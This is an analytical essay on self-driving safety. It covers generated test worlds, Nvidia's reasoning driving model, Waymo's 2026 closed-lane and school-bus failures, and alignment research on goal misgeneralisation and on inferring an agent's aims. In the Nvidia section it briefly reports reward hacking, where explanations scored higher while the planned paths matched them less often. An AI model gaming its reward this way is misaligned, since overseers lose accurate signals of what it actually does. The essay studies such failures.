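One of Waymo's videos shows furniture floating in a flooded cul-de-sac. A convincing picture of floodwater doesn't establish how deep the water is or whether the tyres would still grip, and a car needs both facts. Waymo's recall over flooded lanes shows that these facts matter in practice.

The engineers also have to decide what the car should do in the generated scene. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light because an out-of-control truck is about to hit it from behind. Whether this is correct depends on the danger to people nearby and on whether the rules allow it. The paper therefore replaces correctness with a continuous measure of safety and estimates how often the measure falls below a threshold.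 Even with a perfect simulator, someone would still have to choose the measure and the threshold.

### Errors in generated worlds

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested other driving world models in more detail. Existing driving networks planned routes through worlds that five of these models generated. The plans scored 71 to 79 percent on a measure of safety, progress and comfort when they had no effect on the car's movement. When they controlled the car, it completed only 7 to 14 percent of its route before it crashed, left the road or ran out of time. The driving networks may have caused some of these failures, since similar networks also do badly in conventional simulators. In a separate test, people rated the physical plausibility of generated videos at only about 2 to 3 out of 10. The world models tested were all research models from 2023 to 2025, and Waymo's may be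 much better.

*VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how well video models reproduce the physics of a car. The researchers simulated emergency braking and lane changes at four levels of tyre grip, trained eleven models on the results, and tested them alongside a twelfth without this training. They measured how the car moved in each model's videos. Ten of the twelve models came within 20 percent of the simulation's score for the car's path. The models did worse on whether the motion was physically possible and changed correctly with grip and speed. All twelve reached less than 92 percent of the simulation's score, and nine reached 78 percent or less.

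Such errors are dangerous because they are hard to notice. The shortest stopping distance from speed v is v² / (2μg), where μ is the friction between tyres and road and g is gravity. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), this is about 14 m on a dry road with μ = 0.8, and 38 m on packed snow with μ = 0.3. If cars in a generated snowstorm can stop from that speed in 25 m, a policy that practises there will learn to follow too closely. In Wang and colleagues' test, the model with the best physics ranked ninth of twelve for visual quality, so better-looking footage does not necessarily have better physics. The test is limited, because it covers a single car without traffic and compares generated videos with another simulation.

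A world model can introduce errors at several points. According to *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), an encoder may convert an unfamiliar scene into the nearest familiar one. In one example, the model gives a new maze the walls of a maze from its training data. This is a particular risk with rare events, which are unfamiliar almost by definition. A model may also ignore the car's action and predict the same plausible future whether the car brakes or accelerates.

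Small errors also build up over time. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes long simulations in which objects vanish and the views from different cameras become inconsistent. In October 2026, Google gave selected testers access to Genie 4, the successor to the model that Waymo used (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). Google acknowledges that objects and details can still drift (Popular AI, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*). If a generated pedestrian disappears after walking behind a van, a policy trained in that world may learn to stop accounting for people it can no longer detect.

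### Reasoning about unfamiliar scenes

Nvidia's researchers hope a car can handle rare events better if it first works out what is going on. The model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and then plans a path for about the next six seconds.

To train it, Nvidia collected 700,000 video segments with explanations, most written by AI models such as GPT-5 and the rest by people. The annotators first listed what mattered in the two seconds before a decision, which kept them from citing causes that appeared only later. They then chose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list, and wrote an explanation linking the decisions to their causes.

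Nvidia compared the model with a version that planned paths without reasoning, in 75 difficult simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each.

| Result | Path only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| Close encounter with another road user | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
| Distance between such events | 0.38 ± 0.04 km | 0.50 ± 0.08 km |
| The same, leaving out encounters that were not the car's fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 km | 0.87 ± 0.18 km |

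The 25 percent reduction that Nvidia reports in the second row amounts to less than one scenario out of 75 and is well within the margins of error. The reduction in off-road driving is more convincing. Reasoning made almost no difference when only events that were the car's fault are counted. The test provides little evidence about large evasive manoeuvres, because the other vehicles and pedestrians followed recordings and Nvidia left out events in which the car had strayed more than 4 m from the recorded path.

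Nvidia then trained the model further by reinforcement learning, adding rewards one at a time. An AI judge scored the explanations from 0 to 5, and a simple program checked whether the planned path matched the explanation.

| Rewards | Explanation score | Path matches explanation | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Explanation | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
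| Explanation and match | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Explanation, match and safety | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

Before this training, the model sometimes overlooked important details. In one scene, it described smooth traffic behind a red car and missed the construction barriers. After training, it mentioned the traffic cones and planned to move right. But when Nvidia rewarded only the explanations, the explanations improved while the model's planned paths matched them less often, which is a mild form of reward hacking.

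The last row comes close to a repair test because Nvidia kept the same starting network and training method and added a reward for safety. Close encounters fell from 6.2 to 3.7 percent. Nvidia gives no margins of error for these figures, but they suggest that some of the apparent lack of skill in difficult scenes comes from an objective that gives too little weight to danger.

Writing the explanation takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds that Nvidia's model needs for each plan. Waymo (2026) considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space to drive on their own. Nvidia's timing suggests that short explanations and a powerful processor can solve the speed problem. Nvidia also used the model to drive a car through city traffic without human intervention, but does not give the distance.

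### LeCun's case for a separate objective

Building the world model takes far more work than specifying the objective. Nvidia's dataset contains 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. The part of Nvidia's reward that scores the path has three terms, for staying close to what the human driver did, avoiding collisions and driving smoothly. If the objective is that small, engineers could write it by hand in a separate module and check it.

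Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design of this kind in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor module proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the states s that would follow, and a cost module scores them. The actor then adjusts its proposal to lower

total cost = Σ [ fixed cost(s_t) + learned cost(s_t) ]

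The designers write the fixed cost, and training cannot change it. The learned cost comes from a network that estimates how much fixed cost the agent will incur later.

With this separation, the world model could learn from recordings of bad drivers as well as good ones, because it only has to predict what happens. If a regulator wanted cars to leave larger gaps, engineers could change the cost without retraining the world model, though they would have to update the learned cost to match. The repair test would also become much easier, since engineers could replace one module, rerun a failure and see whether the replacement prevented it.

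### The pointers problem

The cost module still has to refer to things in the world. Suppose engineers write

cost = 1,000 × [collision] + 50 × [drove on a closed road] + 5 × [failed to yield]

where each bracket is 1 if the event happens in the predicted future and 0 if it does not. The module receives only the compact state, whose numbers come without labels, and something has to work out from them whether a road is closed. In 2020 the alignment researcher John Wentworth called this the pointers problem. People's values concern things as they appear in people's own models of the world, and a designer has to find whatever corresponds to those things in the machine's model, if anything does. MIRI's agent that could not locate diamond in its own physics had the same difficulty.

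Of the three terms in the formula, collision is the easiest to locate, because a program can check whether two shapes overlap, though this check also counts a branch brushing the roof. Whether a car yielded depends on what the other driver would otherwise have done, which is why the researchers in Tartu could not find a general test for it. A world model that ignores the car's own actions cannot be used to answer that question, however realistic its images are.

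A road is closed when somebody has decided to close it. The evidence of that decision may be a row of cones, a police officer's gesture or a barrier that has fallen over, but cones stacked on the verge do not mean the road is closed. A model can predict every pixel of these scenes without representing whether the road is closed.

Hand-written categories do not avoid the problem. Hawke and colleagues warned that a system built on them might misinterpret a pedestrian walking a bicycle. Uber's software had already made this mistake with Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, so even a very large penalty for hitting pedestrians would not have applied to her.

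Rare events make this harder still. Suppose 1 stretch of road in 10,000 is closed, and a detector recognises 95 percent of closed stretches and wrongly flags 1 open stretch in 1,000. Over a million stretches, it finds 95 of the 100 closures and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten is real. A car with a large but reasonable penalty for entering closed roads would repeatedly stop on open ones. Its engineers might then lower the penalty to keep traffic moving, which would introduce a fault in the objective to compensate for a weakness in the world model.

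Engineers could fix many failures to recognise closed roads by collecting labelled examples, training a better detector and connecting it to the cost module. A world model that already distinguishes roadworks from other scenes should need fewer examples. A defender of LeCun's design could therefore argue that finding closed roads is simply a perception task. But the people who label the examples have to decide whether a lane with one fallen cone counts as closed, and they can't settle that by predicting the scene more accurately.

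Yielding may be easier to describe in words than in a formula. Nvidia's fixed list of decisions defines it as slowing or stopping to give priority to particular road users, and annotators can use their judgement to apply that definition. The model learned to use such terms in its explanations. Even after all the extra training, the program that compared explanations with paths found that they didn't match in about one case in six, so teaching a model to name a decision does not guarantee that the car will carry it out.

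## Waymo cars at closed freeways and stopped school buses

Everyone agrees that cars should stay out of closed lanes, though it can be hard to tell whether a lane with one fallen cone is closed. According to Education Week (2026), every US state also requires cars on an undivided two-lane road to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading, but the laws vary for wider roads. Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly broken both rules, although Waymo meant them to obey. Tesla's cars, in contrast, rolled through stop signs because Tesla chose to let them.

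### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo tried to fix the freeway problem several times in 2026. The dates up to June come mainly from Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, and the start of the first pause comes from The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. For the autumn, the sources are *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), which draw on a second recall report.

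| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into work zones in Phoenix |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 19 | Waymo stops all freeway service |
| June 8 | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updates their software, and starts returning to freeways on June 25 |
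| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| November 6 | Waymo updates the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" |
| November 9 | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| November 11 | California bans Waymo from its freeways |
| November 17 | Waymo says it has restricted freeway service in its other markets too |
| November 19 | Waymo files a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 cars, with no fix yet |

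The first two rows add up to 13 entries. The true number is probably higher, because Waymo told NHTSA that it had also considered "other events".

Waymo's filing left open whether the cars in May had wrongly put other hazards first, missed the work zone, or both. A car can wrongly put other hazards first even if its objective is sound, because it may misjudge how likely they are. Suppose a car is driving beside a coned-off lane when a truck on its other side seems to drift towards it. Its engineers have scored a collision with the truck at −1,000 and entering the work zone at −40, and moving over would certainly avoid the truck. If the real chance of a collision is 1 percent, staying has an expected value of −10, which is better than −40, so the car should stay. If the car overestimates the chance at 5 percent, it calculates −50 for staying and enters the work zone.

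An engineer reading the log would find that the car had put avoiding the truck ahead of obeying the closure. Both scores were right, and the car's only error was its prediction about the truck. A second car might predict the truck correctly but score the work zone at −5, and it would also drive in. Waymo's wording covers both cars, though the first needs a better world model and the second a better objective. If the truck really had a 5 percent chance of hitting the car, entering the work zone would be the right choice under the original scores. Even a short rule like "do not enter a closed road" therefore needs an exception for emergencies, and someone has to decide how serious the emergency must be.

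The June update changed recognition and priorities at the same time, and also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a work zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better. This helps a car that would miss the signs, but only if the closure was planned and Waymo knows about it. These changes together were not enough, because the cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. If the new priority was high enough, the remaining fault must lie in recognition or prediction, but Waymo has not published the scores needed to settle this.

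The second recall does not settle the question either. Wilkins quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, crediting it to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) but linking to the recall report. The phrase may describe one fault or two, because a car that does not recognise a closed lane will usually fail to avoid it.

Waymo's last two measures were meant to keep cars away from freeway closures, not to repair the world model or the objective directly. Three days after the first, a November 6 update, three cars still entered closed lanes. Waymo then took its cars off freeways altogether. This is a sensible response for a company that has not found the fault, because it works whether the fault lies in the world model or the objective, but it does not make the cars any better at handling closed lanes.

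Potter counts this as the second halt to freeway rides in 2026 (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV's order applied only to California, but Waymo voluntarily extended the pause to its other freeway markets. The DMV will keep its restriction until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

### The highway patrol's traffic break

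The DMV also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, in which a Waymo car seemed to try to get around California Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars put on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This clears a stretch of road ahead where crews can remove debris or deal with an accident. A widely shared video shows the Waymo car trying to pass. Rivers adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked that too.

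At least three explanations fit the video. The car may have misclassified the patrol car as an ordinary vehicle moving slowly and erratically, which would have been reasonable to go around. It may have correctly detected that police were holding back traffic, but given too much weight to making progress. Or it may have followed the usual rule that drivers get out of the way of a vehicle with flashing lights, without the exception that they must stay behind it during a traffic break. Each explanation calls for a different fix, but an outsider who sees only the car's path cannot tell which is correct.

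The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on a stretch of freeway with no cones or signs, so the improvement may never have applied.

Hogan argues that such situations are hard because driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the first one anyway. This is persuasive, although a rule does apply, since drivers have to obey the police. The car has to recognize that an officer weaving a patrol car across the road is ordering drivers to stay back, just as it has to recognize that a row of cones means somebody has closed the lane.

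On the same day as its second freeway recall, Waymo filed another for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car may have lost the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, a fault like that of Uber's software, which discarded Elaine Herzberg's tracking history whenever it reclassified her. Or it may have kept a record of the officer but followed a rule that cancels an instruction when the person giving it disappears from view. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, before it filed the recall.

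### Why cars drove away from stopped school buses

The first school-bus case to attract attention happened in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a bus with its red lights flashing, its stop arm extended on the left, and another arm extended at the front to keep children from walking too close. A driverless Waymo car came out of a side street on the bus's right. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, passing near children who were getting off, and continued down the road along the bus's left side.

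In December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars and explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. This software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

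In November, Waymo changed the software so that clearing the way no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo had changed the prediction in a separate release, so its account comes close to a repair test on public roads.

| Software | Prediction method | Which came first | Behaviour, by Waymo's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 2025 | Old | Clearing the way | This fault did not appear |
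| August release | New | Clearing the way | Cars sometimes drove on |
| November update | Waymo mentions no return to the old method | Waiting for the bus | Cars should wait |

The first two rows suggest that going back to the old prediction method would have been enough to prevent the failure. Waymo expected the change of priority to be enough too. The failure therefore required both faults, as with the two mild faults in the cones example.

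The two repairs are still not equally good. A bus that is unloading children is not trying to leave, so a car that predicts it is blocking that bus is wrong. But the car might really be blocking a different priority vehicle, such as a public bus waiting behind it. With perfect predictions and the old priority, it would then drive past the children for a reason its software treated as valid. The priority already lacked the necessary exception before August, but the old predictions had kept this from causing trouble. Engineers who test only behaviour can therefore easily miss a fault in the objective, and then expose it when they change the world model.

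The table simplifies one thing, because the November release also contained other changes to the cars' behaviour around school buses.

### Violations after the update

On November 20, 2025, a lawyer for the Austin, Texas, school district wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the school year began. Five of these violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of November 5, that software updates were in place. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

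These five cases are weaker evidence against the update than they seem, because Waymo installed it gradually between November 5 and 17 and the cars involved may not have received it yet. Later cases happened after the installation ended. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* quotes a district official on a video from December 1, in which the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute before a Waymo car passed. Education Week describes a car that went through an opposing lane on December 19 as a child prepared to cross the street. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports a further case on March 25, 2026.

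Some incidents do not match the cause Waymo gave. The recall covered cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus and then moved on. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, an Austin official said the cars treated a bus like a stop sign and some did not stop at all. A car that never stops may have missed the bus's signals, and changing how cars behave while waiting would not fix that.

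A case from January 12, 2026, had yet another cause. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered no. The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

The car had stopped and asked the right question, and a correct answer would probably have kept it waiting, so the result of the repair test is fairly clear. The false belief came from a person, but Waymo had also decided how far the car should rely on that person. A wrong yes from an agent delays the passengers by a minute or so, while a wrong no can put a child in danger. Waymo could therefore let one agent tell a car to wait, but require a second agent, or the car's own cameras, to confirm that it may go. This change to the decision rule would help even if the agents made as many mistakes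 as before.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened after Waymo finished the update. The problem therefore persisted, but the update may still have reduced it. The faulty August software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and much more time has passed since. If, to use invented numbers, 40 incidents occurred in those nine weeks and 60 in the next 40 weeks of school, most would have come after the update, yet the weekly number would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.5. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), though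 a car can pass a stopped bus without anyone issuing a citation.

When it updated the software in 2025, Waymo believed its cars had become better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Human drivers set a low standard. Education Week cites an estimate of 42 million violations a year by American drivers, and School Bus Fleet reports that human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands recorded in Austin. In the January case, six vehicles passed the bus. But a fair comparison requires knowing how often each group encountered a stopped bus. Nineteen violations would be a rate of 1.9 percent in 1,000 encounters, but about 0.1 percent in 20,000.

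NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for this number. It also asked for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and the movements it had predicted for other road users, and for an explanation of any decision that led to a possible violation. An investigator could use these records to check whether a car had detected the stop arm, and whether it had then predicted that it was in the bus's way. For most of the later violations, the public evidence is video from outside the car, which doesn't show what the car detected or predicted.

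Austin ISD had meanwhile asked Waymo to stop operating while children were traveling to and from school. The district official quoted by Fox Business said that Waymo refused. Stopping would have worked whatever the cause, as the pause on freeways did. Waymo was willing to give up freeway trips until it had a fix but not trips at school times, perhaps because it trusted its update more or expected to lose more business. Its engineers could not have made that decision by improving the cars' perception.

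### Eighty-two percent fewer injury crashes

Waymo has a strong safety record despite these failures. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. Rivers cites another Waymo figure, 95 percent fewer serious crashes.

The calculation behind a figure like this is simple:

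reduction = 1 − (robotaxi crashes per mile) / (human crashes per mile)

A reduction of 82 percent means that the robotaxis had 0.18 times as many injury crashes per mile as the human benchmark. Choosing a fair benchmark is difficult. Crash rates differ between cities and between freeways and city streets, so the benchmark has to reflect where the robotaxis drive. It also has to account for minor crashes that people never report. Counting every crash a car is involved in, whoever caused it, avoids arguments about fault, but the resulting figure doesn't measure how often the robotaxis drive badly.

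Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. If comparable human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, a figure invented for simplicity, they would have 270 over this distance, compared with about 49 for Waymo. Random variation might move the 49 up or down by about 14, which would put the reduction between about 77 and 87 percent. An error in the benchmark is a more serious possibility, but it would have to be very large for Waymo's cars to be more dangerous than human drivers.

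The crash rate is a poor measure of how well Waymo cars follow the rules on closed lanes and stopped school buses, mainly because breaking those rules rarely causes a crash. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn's closed-lane incidents or from the behaviour that led to the school-bus recall. These violations therefore add nothing to the number of injury crashes, and the figure would still be 82 percent if Waymo had prevented all of them.

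Rare situations also have little effect on an average even when they do cause crashes. In the same example, suppose one in 1,000 human injury crashes happens on a closed road. Human drivers would then have 0.27 such crashes over 270 million miles. If Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous there, they would have 2.7. Adding those to the 49 would lower the reduction from 82 to 81 percent. The reduction would stay large because ordinary driving, which Waymo's cars are good at, makes up nearly all of the miles.

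A few entries without a collision also don't show that entering a closed lane is safe. If each entry had a 24 percent chance of a collision, eleven in a row would still pass without one about one time in twenty. At the usual 95 percent level, the autumn's eleven incidents therefore rule out only risks higher than 24 percent per entry. Even that assumes the incidents were independent, which they were not. Five of the Phoenix entries happened on one day, and seven cars drove between cones in the Bay Area on another. Cars running the same software can repeat the same mistake at the same place, whereas people make different mistakes. If a road worker had been standing behind those cones, all seven cars might have driven towards that worker.

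Waymo and the DMV judged the freeway incidents by different standards. Waymo stressed that the Highway 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV found an imminent hazard because cars kept entering places where people were working. RDW and Sweden had disagreed similarly about Tesla's speeding.

The DMV has the better argument about closed roads, because the rule does more than prevent crashes. It also lets a crew work with their backs to traffic and lets a child cross in front of a bus without judging the speed of every approaching car. This works only if drivers obey the rule even when the lane looks empty. In the school-bus recall, Waymo pointed out that its cars could still detect and avoid people while driving past a bus. That probably made the violations less dangerous, but a child beside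 the bus couldn't know that the car would avoid them.

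## Telling a wrong aim from a lack of skill

Alignment researchers have asked whether behaviour alone, such as a video of a car passing a school bus, can show if a system lacked skill or had the wrong aim. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, was among the first to make this distinction explicit for trained systems. Engineers usually measure how well a system copes with new situations by a single number, the fall in its performance. Mikulik proposed asking separately whether the system keeps its capabilities in a new situation and whether it keeps its objective. A system can do badly because it breaks down, or because it competently achieves something its designers did not want.

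An agent that keeps its capabilities but pursues the wrong aim can do worse than one that loses its capabilities too. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers gave it a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that partner too and was penalised repeatedly. An agent that moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

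A lack of skill is not always safer than a wrong aim, though. A confused car on a freeway can kill people, unlike a confused agent among coloured spheres. Mikulik was mainly worried about systems capable enough to hinder attempts to shut them down, and no robotaxi is that capable. Mikulik also admitted that nobody had an obvious way to measure the two dimensions separately.

### The coin that moved

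*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the first experiments to show the second kind of failure. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

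They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but getting the coin and going right had earned the same points during training, and the agent had learned to go right.

This is hard to see from the raw score, which can look like partial success. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them, but a script that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50 percent, because the coin often lay on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from its skill at staying alive.

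Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent far more likely to go for the coin. For a car that has learned to avoid machinery instead of closed lanes, the equivalent fix would be to add some closed lanes without machinery to the simulator.

### Later findings on goal misgeneralisation

In CoinRun the two goals were indistinguishable during training, but an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the training data is enough to tell them apart. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small world where monsters chased it. The agent could pick up shields for protection but earned no reward for them. In training runs of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present. In longer tests, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on runs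 of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, did not make this mistake.

A wrong goal can persist through training partly because the situations that reveal it are rare. Suppose 1 training road in 10,000 has a closed lane without machinery, and a car that drives into it loses 50 points. The wrong goal then lowers the average score by only 0.005 points per road, so training does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training on average reward is vulnerable in this way whenever the situations that separate two goals are rare enough. It also proves that minimising the agent's worst shortfall from the best possible result, instead of its average shortfall, is a robust alternative. In driving, that method depends on a simulator that can produce the rare situations.

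More recently, Brown and Young (2026) studied which goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then retrained copies of them to find a different object. They tested 108 of these agents on 276 pairs of objects, many of which no agent had seen. Nothing in the training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, yet the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In 89.73 percent of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

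Shape usually mattered more than colour, and goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. If larger networks behave the same way, a company that retrains a driving network on a new objective cannot assume the new objective has replaced the old one.

### Three explanations of one car

Moving the coin revealed what the CoinRun agent had learned, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that testing does not always reveal an agent's aim, however many tests are run. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what a person wants from what the person does. Their proof uses nothing specific to people, so it also applies to a car.

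Let π be the agent's policy and R a reward that scores each action a in each situation s. The reward represents the agent's aim. A planner p turns a reward into a policy and represents the agent's capability, including all its skill, mistakes and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) explains the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π.

For any policy, define a reward that gives 1 point for whatever the agent does:

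R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

Three pairs now explain the policy perfectly.

- A planner that picks the highest-scoring action, with the reward R_π, always picks π(s), the only action that scores 1.
- A planner that picks the lowest-scoring action, with the reward −R_π, also picks π(s), the only action that scores −1.
- A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π works with any reward at all, including one that is 0 everywhere.

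That completes the proof. The pairs agree in every possible situation, so no further observation can separate them.

A car might keep driving whether or not its lane is closed. In the table, fixing the objective means scoring −40 for entering a closed lane and 4 for leaving it, as in the cones example. Fixing the planner means making it choose the option with the highest score.

| Explanation | Score for driving on | Score for leaving | At a closed lane, with only the objective repaired | With only the planner repaired |
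|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of R | 1 | 0 | Leaves | Drives in |
| Minimiser of −R | −1 | 0 | Drives in | Leaves |
| Fixed policy | 0 | 0 | Drives in | Could do either |

If the car is a maximiser, it has a bad aim and pursues it perfectly. If it is a minimiser, leaving scores higher, but the car picks the lowest-scoring option. If it follows a fixed policy, it has no preference that could be wrong. The three cars behave identically until someone repairs them, but the repair test gives a different answer for each.

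More natural explanations, such as the car failing to detect the cones, also fit the behaviour. In fact, behaviour alone cannot rule out any aim, because for any reward there is some planner that turns it into the observed policy.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, does not help tell a wrong aim from a lack of skill. Many strange theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually use this preference to reject most of them. But it does not rule out the theory that a car staying on the freeway is trying to leave and always choosing the opposite, even though nobody would seriously propose that.

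They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take any sensible pair, such as one in which the car wants to avoid closed lanes but sees cones poorly. A program can apply the planner to the reward to get the policy, then turn the policy into any of the three odd pairs with a few more lines. So

length of odd pair ≤ length of sensible pair + c

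where c is small in any reasonable programming language. The odd pairs are therefore always among the simplest explanations. Reversing both halves of a sensible pair also adds very little, since it takes only two minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a driver who wants to avoid crashes and is good at it from one who wants to crash and is terrible at it. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count a program's running time, and find that these do not help either.

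They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is usually much more complex than the odd ones, because it has to specify which mistakes the agent makes and how large they are. Even if it were equally simple, simplicity would not single it out. An observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about what counts as rational or what an agent is likely to want, and cannot get these from observation alone.

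### What people and designers know besides behaviour

People routinely tell mistakes from intentions, and they start very young. In *Unwilling versus unable*, by Behne, Carpenter and colleagues, a woman offered toys to infants but sometimes failed to hand them over, either because she was teasing the infants or because she dropped the toy. Infants of nine months and older reacted with more impatience when she was unwilling than when she was unable. Six-month-olds showed no such difference.

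Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make these judgements and often agree on them, and conclude that people must share normative assumptions. These assumptions work well on other people, who have similar bodies and mostly want similar things. A trained network may make mistakes that no person would make, so an observer who relies on the same assumptions can misjudge it without noticing.

Designers can also use evidence other than the agent's behaviour. In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, one commenter describes a robot that searches for a plan that scores well under a reward its engineers wrote. The search may fail to find a good plan on a difficult task. The engineers can read the reward and calculate that a better plan existed, so the failure is clearly due to a lack of skill. The commenter had heard that this happens with the planners in real self-driving cars.

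Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point with a game of poker, in which Alice calls Bob's bet. If she wants to win his money, her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above half. If she wants to please him by losing, it estimates the chance from Bob's confident manner and calls if that chance is below half. She calls either way, but anyone who reads the program can tell what she wants, provided the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that.

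Engineers who write a planner know what its variables represent because they chose them. The theorem therefore does not prevent investigators from finding the aim of a hand-written system such as Tesla's rolling-stop function. It does apply to the people who wrote the system, which is why investigators could not tell from Uber's braking rules what its engineers valued. When a network learns its own variables, nobody has chosen what they represent, so investigators have to find out what each part represents.

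### Tests, and what each one assumes

Engineers could test whether the car lacked information by rerunning the scene with a message saying that the lane is closed. If the car now leaves, it probably lacked that information, assuming that the message changed only the car's information about the lane. A car that had learned to obey such messages for their own sake would leave too. If the car still drives in, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may never have learned to use the message. For example, when the Tartu researchers hid the stop lines, their network's behaviour hardly changed. The car may have been indifferent to the lines or may never have learned what they meant.

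Engineers can instead change the reward, retrain the car and see whether it behaves better. An improvement would not show that the aim had been wrong, because retraining adjusts the whole network and can change the car's skill as well as its priorities. The test also fails for goal misgeneralisation. Raising the coin's value from 10 points to 100 could not have separated "get the coin" from "go right", because pursuing either goal would still have earned the same reward in every training level.

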